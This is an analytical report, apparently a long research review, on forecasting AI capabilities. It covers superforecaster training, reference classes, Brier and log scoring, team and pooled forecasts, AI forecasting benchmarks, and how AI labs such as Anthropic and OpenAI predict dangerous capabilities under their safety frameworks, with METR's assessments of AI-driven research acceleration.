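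More training in political reasoning might not have helped. The Good Judgment Project's course taught people to consider what powerful actors want and how institutions behave, which the Cybench forecasters were already doing. They gave too much weight to a plausible story about companies' motives. They could have tested that story by checking how often companies had published results on similar tests.

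Splitting the question in two would also have helped. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that a model will reach a certain score by December, and a 70% chance that its developer will publish the score in time if it does. The chance of a published score is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Writing down both numbers lets her see later which one was wrong. A lab that forecasts its own models mostly avoids this problem, because it can see their scores whether or not it publishes them.

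### Which past to start from

The hardest error to train away is a bad choice of reference class. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) compares two explanations from a 2019 tournament in which forecasters predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Psychologists call the first approach, reasoning from the details of the case, the inside view, and the second, treating the case as one of many, the outside view.

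Karvetski and colleagues found that the best forecasters took the outside view more often, mentioning reference classes more and writing more about the past. This is better evidence than the boxes that Good Judgment Project volunteers ticked, because it comes from what forecasters wrote. The team trained a program on 200 explanations to recognise those that used a reference class, then applied it to each person's first explanation of a forecast. Training and teamwork moved other people's explanations in the same direction.

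However, the program detects only whether someone used a reference class, mainly from words such as "year", "last" and "average", and not whether the class was a good one. Karvetski and colleagues warn that a crude class can mix cases that don't belong together. Also, very few of the questions were about technology. In the 2019 tournament, 70% were about politics or international relations and 4% were about technology, a category that included nuclear accidents and a telecoms merger.

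Critics can argue that the outside view made superforecasters too sceptical about AI. They earned their reputations mostly on political and economic questions, where dramatic changes are rare and a forecaster can do well by predicting little change. If they brought this habit to AI in 2022, they would have noted that benchmark scores rarely jump by 40 points in a year, and that no AI system had ever won gold at the mathematics olympiad. Both observations were true and made fast progress look unlikely.

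Forecasts of training costs fit this argument well. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that this was a massive underestimate and that a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Participants who gave low forecasts argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that any increase could not last, and that large companies were cutting spending. The experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, so arguments from past costs persuaded even people who knew the field.

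The reply is that these forecasters used the outside view badly. The outside view includes past rates of change as well as levels, and a person who asked how fast language models had been improving would have expected much more than one who asked how often AI had won a mathematics medal. When the MMLU benchmark came out in September 2020, most models scored close to the 25% that random guessing would give, but GPT-3 reached 44%. By June 2022 the record was 67.5%. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament could see this improvement without knowing how the models worked.

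This reply is convincing for forecasts made in 2022, but less so for those made in 2021. When MATH came out, the best model scored about 7%, and its creators found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. They wrote that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. A forecaster who followed this trend would therefore have expected slow progress too.

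*Developing expert political judgment* shows how much a starting estimate can depend on the choice of reference class. Before the US invasion in 2003, US intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of countries then had or probably had nuclear weapons. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well raises the share to about 13%, and among Middle Eastern countries it was about 17%. The highest figure is about four times the lowest, but any of the three would have given the agencies reason to be less confident. Reference classes for AI can lead to opposite conclusions. In July 2022, assuming no change implied a MATH score of 50% a year later, while extending the trend of the previous 16 months implied 85%.

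Relying on recent trends does not solve the problem either. Cotra used them in January 2026 to forecast AI's time horizon, and gave only about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Her forecast soon looked too low. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she recalls deciding that her prediction about mathematics papers had also failed, after AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems. When she checked the prediction's wording, though, it was less clear than she had assumed whether it had failed.

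A general course on reference classes would probably not have prevented the large misses of 2021 and 2022, and might have encouraged some of them. A better course would have people write down several classes, work out the forecast each implies, and widen their range when those forecasts disagree. One of the classes should be earlier forecasts of AI. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament used earlier forecasts this way, treating the contest's large miss on MATH as a warning not to underestimate progress again. But the same reasoning would have made the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench worse.

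Superforecasters' caution about AI may still prove right on questions with later deadlines. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

### What calibration can do about a surprise

The olympiad question shows that better calibration can improve the score only a little when an unlikely event happens. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by July 2025. Suppose training had taught them that events they consider this unlikely happen more often than they think, and they had said 10%. The table shows how this would have changed their Brier score (0 to 1 scale) and their log penalty, another proper scoring rule. The log penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to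 what happened. Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 0.001 | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | 0.007 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.010 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.7 | 0.69 |

Raising the forecast from 2.3% to 10% more than quadruples the probability but improves the Brier score only from 0.95 to 0.81. The log penalty falls more, from 3.8 to 2.3, because it is much harsher on misplaced near certainty. The 10% forecast still scores badly on both measures.

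The improvement is also smaller over many forecasts, because most unlikely events don't happen. Suppose a person gives 2.3% to each event on a long list, and 10% of the events happen. Her average Brier score is about 0.096. If she says 10% every time, she is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.090. That improves her Brier score by 6% and her average log penalty by 18%. To do much better, she would have to know which events were more likely than the rest. If fewer than about 6% of the events happened, raising her forecasts to 10% would make her Brier score worse.

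A small change in the score can still matter a great deal to a lab. Suppose a lab starts preparing safeguards whenever the chance of a dangerous capability reaches 5%. It would start work at a forecast of 10% but not at 2.3%. For rare but serious outcomes, a lab should check whether training moves forecasts across its decision thresholds, and whether the outcomes happen often enough to justify the change.

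### Errors of method and missing information

We can treat an error as one of method, which training could have prevented, if a careful person could have avoided it using only what was public on the day of the forecast. By this test, training or a good checklist could have prevented the impossible RE-Bench scores and the tournament forecasts that overlooked Minerva. Either could also have helped people who called Cybench hard without checking how fast scores were rising.

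Some improvement may require little more than asking researchers for numerical forecasts. After the contest's first results in 2022, Steinhardt had the impression from casual conversations that AI researchers had underestimated progress even more than the contest's forecasters had. When researchers gave numerical forecasts in that year's tournament, with small rewards for accuracy, they did better than he had expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this as an improvement in machine-learning researchers' calibration, but the conversations and the tournament involved different people answering in different ways. Steinhardt concluded that experts could forecast accurately "given a bit of training and the correct incentives".

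Other errors occurred because forecasters lacked information. In 2021, nobody outside Google could have known that it would publish a model as good as Minerva on the day the contest's first question closed. Training can teach people to allow for such events, but not to predict which one will happen or when.

One participant in the 2022 tournament declined to forecast MMLU scores because they had known GPT-4's result for many months before the public did. Staff at an AI company can see its unpublished results, so they have less reason than outsiders to start from a wrong estimate of current capabilities, and more of their errors may come from their forecasting method. But they can't see their competitors' results, and training in probabilistic reasoning can't give them the outcome of a model's training run that hasn't started.

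## Do teams and pooled forecasts help more than training?

In the Good Judgment Project, working in a team usually improved volunteers' forecasts more than the course in probabilistic reasoning did. Pooling many people's forecasts into one helped as well, and it doesn't require anyone to become a better forecaster. But pooling cancels only the errors that people don't share. The staff of an AI lab see the same results and talk to each other every day, so they probably share many errors.

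### Working alone or in a team

In the first season, the organisers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team. Teams had up to 25 members, who discussed the questions on a website but made their own forecasts. The table gives average Brier scores from Mellers and colleagues (0 to 2 scale, lower is better) for questions that stayed open at least a month. "Trained" forecasters took the probability course.

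| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Season 1** | | | |
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, untrained | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw others' forecasts, trained | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, trained | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| **Season 2** | | | |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
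| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Midway through a question in the first season, trained people working alone scored 10% better than untrained people working alone. Untrained people in teams scored 18% better, and trained people in teams 25% better. The figures for the second season were 8%, 18% and 28%.

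In the first season, untrained teams were barely ahead in a question's first week but far ahead in its last, probably because members needed time to find news and share it. A lab may therefore gain less from a team when it needs an answer within a week than when it can keep the question open for three months. But the delay isn't inevitable, since untrained teams in the second season were well ahead from the first week.

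Seeing other people's forecasts without discussing them improved untrained volunteers' scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. Trained volunteers' scores improved more, by up to 0.06 in the last week.

These comparisons slightly overstate the benefit of teamwork, because team members also had lessons on how to run a good team. Hauenstein and colleagues dispute the benefits of both teams and training in their reanalysis. Teamwork also takes more time than a 45-minute course, since it goes on all season.

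### Elite teams

After the first season, the organisers put the 60 best performers into five teams of 12. These superforecasters did far better than everyone else in the second season. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. AI researchers who are busy training models are unlikely to forecast that often.

Superforecasters would have done well in any setting, so their accuracy alone doesn't show how much the elite teams helped. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) estimated the teams' effect by comparing people who barely qualified for an invitation with people who barely missed one. The two groups were about equally skilled, so the comparison is close to a randomised experiment. An invitation improved accuracy in the next season by 0.265 standard deviations, or about a quarter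 of the usual spread of scores on a question. Some people declined the invitation but still counted as invited, so the effect of joining was probably larger.

This shows that joining an elite team helps, but not which part of joining helps. The people who just missed out stayed in their existing conditions, and some of them worked alone or without training. Those who joined got training, excellent teammates and a flattering title all at once. In the same study, which covered the second and third seasons, ordinary teams did only slightly better than individuals. A lab that simply puts its researchers into groups should expect much weaker results than the superforecasters achieved.

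### What the better teams discussed

Horowitz and colleagues also studied the explanations that team members wrote for their forecasts. Members of elite teams wrote more and longer explanations than members of other teams, and kept writing them after their first. Their discussions were also less dominated by one person. The most talkative member of an elite team typically posted three to six times as often as the average member. In other teams, the most talkative member posted at least eight times as often as the average member on about half of the questions.

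Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, even after Horowitz and colleagues controlled for training and elite status. The benefit levelled off once about 40% of the team took part.

To see what people wrote about, the researchers used a program that groups words into topics by which ones tend to occur together. They set it to find 45 topics. One covered cooperation, such as thanking teammates or following their lead, another covered sharing information, and a third covered probabilistic reasoning, with words such as "assume", "distribution" and "chance".

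In elite teams, explanations that combined cooperation with either kind of analysis were associated with more accurate forecasts, but explanations that showed only cooperation or only analysis were not. In a typical good explanation, a forecaster might build on a teammate's research and then work out what it implies for the probability.

The evidence for probabilistic reasoning is weaker than the study's abstract implies. Its combination with cooperation was significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers found no such pattern in ordinary teams. With 45 topics, a few were likely to look important by chance. The researchers also didn't assign people to write in a particular way, so good forecasters may simply write better explanations.

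A lab would also find it hard to copy these teams' working conditions. Most members used pseudonyms, the teams had no appointed leaders, and everyone could see how accurate each teammate had been. Members also didn't have to agree on a single number. In a lab meeting, the person running the project may speak first, and a junior researcher may not want to contradict them.

### From many forecasts to one

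Suppose five researchers estimate the chance that their next model will score at least 80% on a benchmark. They say 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 95%. Their lab can combine these forecasts in several ways.

| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Median (the middle forecast) | 75% |
| Mean | 76% |
| Mean, counting the people who said 80% and 95% twice | 79% |
| Average of the log-odds | 79% |
| Average of the log-odds, multiplied by 1.5 | 88% |

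The median is the safest way to pool forecasts when someone may have misread the question, because one extreme answer hardly changes it. The mean uses everyone's number, but one person can distort it more easily.

Weighting gives more influence to people with better track records, who in this example are the two who said 80% and 95%. It works only if the records reflect skill rather than luck.

The last method, which forecasters call extremizing, pushes the average away from 50%. The lab converts each probability to log-odds, averages them, multiplies the average by a number above 1, and converts the result back to a probability.

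One good reason to make a group's forecast more confident than its average member's is that random errors pull the mean towards 50%, as *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains. If the evidence justifies 95%, a researcher can err 20 points low and say 75%, but can't err 20 points high, because probabilities stop at 100%. This asymmetry biases the mean but not the median.

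The other reason, which *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes as the usual one, is that people know different things. Suppose two researchers both start at 50%. Each then sees a different, unrelated test result that triples the odds of success, so each says 75%. Someone who saw both results would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%. The average of their forecasts, 75%, is therefore too cautious. But if both had seen the same result, 75% would be right, and pushing it higher would make them overconfident. A lab whose staff all see the same evaluations should therefore push its average very little, if at all.

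*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the adjustment should push the forecast away from a prior probability, meaning the estimate people would make before seeing their own evidence, which isn't always 50%. Suppose a dangerous capability has a base rate of 10%, and two researchers have separate evidence that leads each of them to say 30%. Combining their evidence properly gives 62%. Pushing 30% away from 50% would instead lower the forecast, which could delay a lab's safeguards.

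The Good Judgment Project combined several of these methods. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule that averaged forecasts in log-odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or worked hard, and then moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. It did up to 60% better than the simple mean of a control group's forecasts. That figure probably includes the benefits of better forecasters, training and teams, so a lab should expect a much smaller gain from the formula alone.

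A lab has to estimate the size of the push from past questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) proposed a formula with only one number to estimate, the multiplier, which makes it less likely to fit quirks in the data. But almost any set of past forecasts would have scored better with some multiplier, so a lab needs new questions to find out whether its own works.

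### The limit of pooling

Pooling forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That improvement is more than five times the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups. But the median did not beat a forecast that extended the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change.

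Pooling could not fix errors that most participants shared, such as expecting slow progress in mathematics. To see how much shared errors matter, suppose each of n people forecasts a benchmark score. Each person's errors average zero over many questions and have variance s², which is the average squared error. Any two people's errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always makes the same error.

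To find the variance of the average forecast, we add up the n variances, each s², and the n(n − 1) covariances between different people, each rs². We then divide by n²:

Error variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding people shrinks only the second term, (1 − r)/n, so the variance never falls below rs², however many people the lab asks. The table shows how much of one person's error variance remains after pooling.

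| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90% |

If the errors in people's forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts leaves 64% of the variance of a single person's error. If each person's typical error is 10 percentage points, the average's typical error is 8. Averaging the forecasts of just two people with unrelated errors would reduce the error more. Adding 90 more colleagues to the original ten would remove about another 4% of the original variance.

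The 0.6 is an illustration, since no AI lab appears to have published the correlation between its researchers' errors. A lab could estimate this correlation from past forecasts. The formula also assumes that errors average to zero over time. If the whole staff habitually underestimates progress, pooling does not remove that bias.

### What outsiders would add

A lab can lower the correlation between forecasters' errors by including people who don't share its researchers' information and outlook. Suppose it replaces five of its ten researchers with five equally accurate outsiders, and that errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each group but only 0.2 between the groups. The pooled forecast's error variance would fall from 64% of one person's to 44%, whereas adding 90 colleagues to the original ten would lower it only to about 60%.

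However, outsiders may know much less about the lab's models. If their error variance is twice the staff's, an equal mix leaves 65%, slightly worse than ten researchers. Giving the staff three quarters of the weight lowers this to 57%, so even badly informed outsiders can help if their errors differ enough from the staff's.

The lab could make outsiders more accurate by showing them its unpublished results. But the outsiders might then adopt the staff's interpretation along with the data, which would make their errors more similar to the staff's.

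Team discussion has the same drawback. A lab can reduce it by collecting forecasts before people talk, as Steinhardt's research group did when it forecast benchmark scores.

### Markets and polls

A lab could also pool its staff's views through a prediction market. Markets reward people for correcting a wrong price, and traders who are sure of their information can bet more.

*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017) compared prediction markets with polls, in which people state probabilities and receive scores for accuracy. The experiment randomly assigned more than 2,400 Good Judgment Project volunteers to one or the other, and they forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But team polls were more accurate than the markets once the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated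 the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

This suggests that sharing information in discussion helped the forecasts more than the loss of independence hurt them, at least after careful pooling. It also suggests that a lab doesn't need a prediction market. An internal market with only ten or twenty traders might go days without a trade, whereas a poll collects a forecast from everyone.

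A lab that runs a prediction market should still ask its traders for their beliefs directly. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining prices with traders' stated beliefs was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. The traders evidently knew things that the prices did not reflect.

### Arguments between experts and superforecasters

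Bringing in outsiders does not guarantee that they and the experts will learn from each other. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Neither group changed its views of these long-run risks much after months of structured argument, although participants did revise some nearer-term forecasts, such as those for MATH scores and training costs.

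Track records can't settle the long-run disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. If a lab gave more weight to the most accurate participants, its pooled estimate of those risks would hardly change. The lab might do better to keep the two groups' forecasts separate and look for a near-term result they disagree about.

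### AI systems as forecasters

Labs can now get a second forecast from AI systems. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Its questions come from prediction markets, forecasting sites, and data series such as share prices.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test in July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, the first AI system to do so. Forecasters had expected this to take longer. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, and the median expert said 2030.

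Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*|*Not So Fast*.

The superforecasters' scores come from one round of forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although much of their usual accuracy comes from discussion and updating.

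The comparison in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* also favours people in one respect. As one reader pointed out, it sets a single AI system against the median forecast of a crowd, which already benefits from pooling.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price on market questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price. The market questions therefore don't clearly show that people or AI systems can improve on a price they have seen.

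In a more recent comparison, Metaculus pits a team of ten "Pros", forecasters with excellent records on the site, against a team of the ten best AI bots on new questions. The Pros can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which answers part of Good Judgment's criticism. They have led in every season so far, but Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% less. The summer difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individually, though, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

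Pooling more bots made the forecasts worse. A team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points, probably because weak bots counted as much as strong ones. A lab that pools AI forecasts should choose the systems by their track records, as it would with human forecasters.

AI systems can also help people forecast. In an experiment with 991 participants, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. That is at least twice the gain from the Good Judgment Project's course, although the questions and comparison groups differed.

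None of these tests measured how well AI systems predict the abilities of an unreleased model. Many of a lab's questions are also conditional, such as how likely a model is to gain a dangerous skill if the lab doubles its training data. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional questions are hard to score because the lab usually trains the model only one way and never learns what would have happened otherwise.

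## How do AI labs judge upcoming capabilities, and how accurate have they been?

AI companies have predicted some benchmark scores accurately by extrapolating from smaller models. For the capabilities that matter most to safety, they rely largely on staff judgment and publish few numerical forecasts. The short record that outsiders can check is mixed. OpenAI greatly underestimated how soon AI would make important discoveries. Anthropic's private estimate of how much its progress had accelerated was close to what outside evaluators later found, but its public report was more reassuring.

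### What safety frameworks ask companies to predict

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes close to requiring a forecast in its threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it can "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause.

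The policy illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of growth would happen in one, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Because the policy uses the word "expect", Anthropic can declare the threshold met based on a forecast. But the policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be to count as expected, so two executives could agree that a doubling has a 60% chance and still disagree about whether the company expects one.

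Another commitment depends on forecasting what competitors will build. Anthropic must delay development as needed if it has built or will soon build a model that crosses this threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay must last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Its staff can't see competitors' unreleased models, so they have much less information for this forecast than for forecasts of Anthropic's own models.

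Anthropic's first policy required a more exact prediction. Its tests had to include enough of a buffer that a model that passed would still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not support this prediction with confidence and that in one area it had used rough predictions instead. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

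OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It must have safeguards in place during the development of a model that reaches Critical. Testing the finished model would be too late for that, so OpenAI needs some idea in advance of which training run might produce a Critical model.

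In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, after its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The precaution proved sensible, because OpenAI later rated several models High, but it can't be scored as a forecast without a probability.

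OpenAI had less warning of the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power the company used for reinforcement learning on models of this class fell by 59% in the following week. An earlier forecast might have let the company prepare those environments before researchers depended on the model.

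The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests, each with an alert level meant to show that a model may become dangerous before the next round of testing. To set that level, staff have to estimate how much a model could improve between tests, so the framework depends on a forecast even though it doesn't require a numerical one.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

The most precise forecasts by AI companies come from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power used in training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI trained models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted this formula:

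L = aC^b + c

L is the loss, C is computing power, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as computing power grows. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss matched it closely.

Loss does not measure what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a programming benchmark. It assumed that each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same proportion. If that proportion is one half and a small model solves a problem 10% of the time, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the computing power would solve it 32%, 56% and 75% of the time.

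This method works only if small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. A safety team most needs forecasts of abilities that small models never show, and those abilities have no success rate to extrapolate.

Trends can also reverse. One task asked models to judge from the odds whether a bet had been wise, even if it had turned out badly. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

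Meta used a similar method for its Llama 3 models in 2024 and slightly underestimated the largest model's score on a science benchmark. Since then, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage. METR notes that measures of text prediction don't capture these improvements. Companies still make forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic shared forecasts of a future model's results with METR in 2026. Anthropic has not published them, so outsiders can't tell how accurate they are.

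In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini models on skills such as hacking and persuasion, and commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when future models would pass the tests. DeepMind does not appear to have published scores for those forecasts, although they could now be checked against several years of new models.

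### Asking the staff

When existing tests become too easy, companies ask their employees for their opinions. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who considered what the model might do with three months of better tools.

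In its review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted earlier research showing that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. A larger sample would only partly fix these problems, because colleagues who work with the same model tend to make the same errors.

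Companies also ask staff how much more productive AI makes them, but answers can differ because people count different things. In a separate survey, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. An engineer who uses AI to build ten charts she would otherwise have skipped has worked far faster on charts but may have added little to the project.

Anthropic's staff have reported large productivity gains from the company's models. In one of its model reports, heavy users reported a median gain of 2x. The LessWrong user wunan, who cites the report, doubts that the true figure was so high. With Mythos, a later model, staff reported about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of 1.55x, and suggests that well-informed employees would say something closer to 1.5x than 4x.

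Records of output don't settle the question either. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put that figure into standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but other METR staff disagree.

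### How developers misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial by METR in 2025 showed how wrong self-reports can be. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. Beforehand, the developers predicted how AI would affect their completion times, and afterwards they estimated the effect. Experts in economics and machine learning also made predictions. The table shows each answer as the time needed with AI for a task that would take 100 minutes without it.

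| | Time with AI (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' prediction | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI tools made the developers 19% slower, yet the developers believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. The trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% slower, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone predicted.

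Experience did little to correct the developers because, unlike weather forecasters, they could not check their estimates against the true answer. Nobody measures how long the same task would have taken without AI. General calibration practice might have made the developers less sure of their estimates, but they would have needed timed comparisons like METR's to learn how much AI changed their speed.

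Newer tools seem to have changed the result. In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up in which returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR also found that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and held back tasks for which they especially wanted it. The follow-up therefore probably missed some of the largest gains, and METR decided to change the trial's design.

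### Anthropic's estimate and METR's

METR was later able to check Anthropic's judgment of its own progress. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers cannot fully check the conclusion.

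Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the published numbers, which come mainly from an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not be surprising) |
| Index of Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
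| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. An outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also found that some of the change came earlier, with strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

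In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

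METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thinks the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then, and that the public report understated the acceleration. SiliconANGLE does quote Anthropic as saying in the report that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

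A probability would have been more informative than "not yet". If we assume the uncertainty around METR's 1.9x estimate roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the confidence interval implies about a 40% chance that the true pace was at least double. That calculation uses October's data and ignores disagreements about method, so 40% isn't the figure Anthropic should have given in August. But it shows that a measurement this imprecise can barely distinguish a pace just under double from one just over it.

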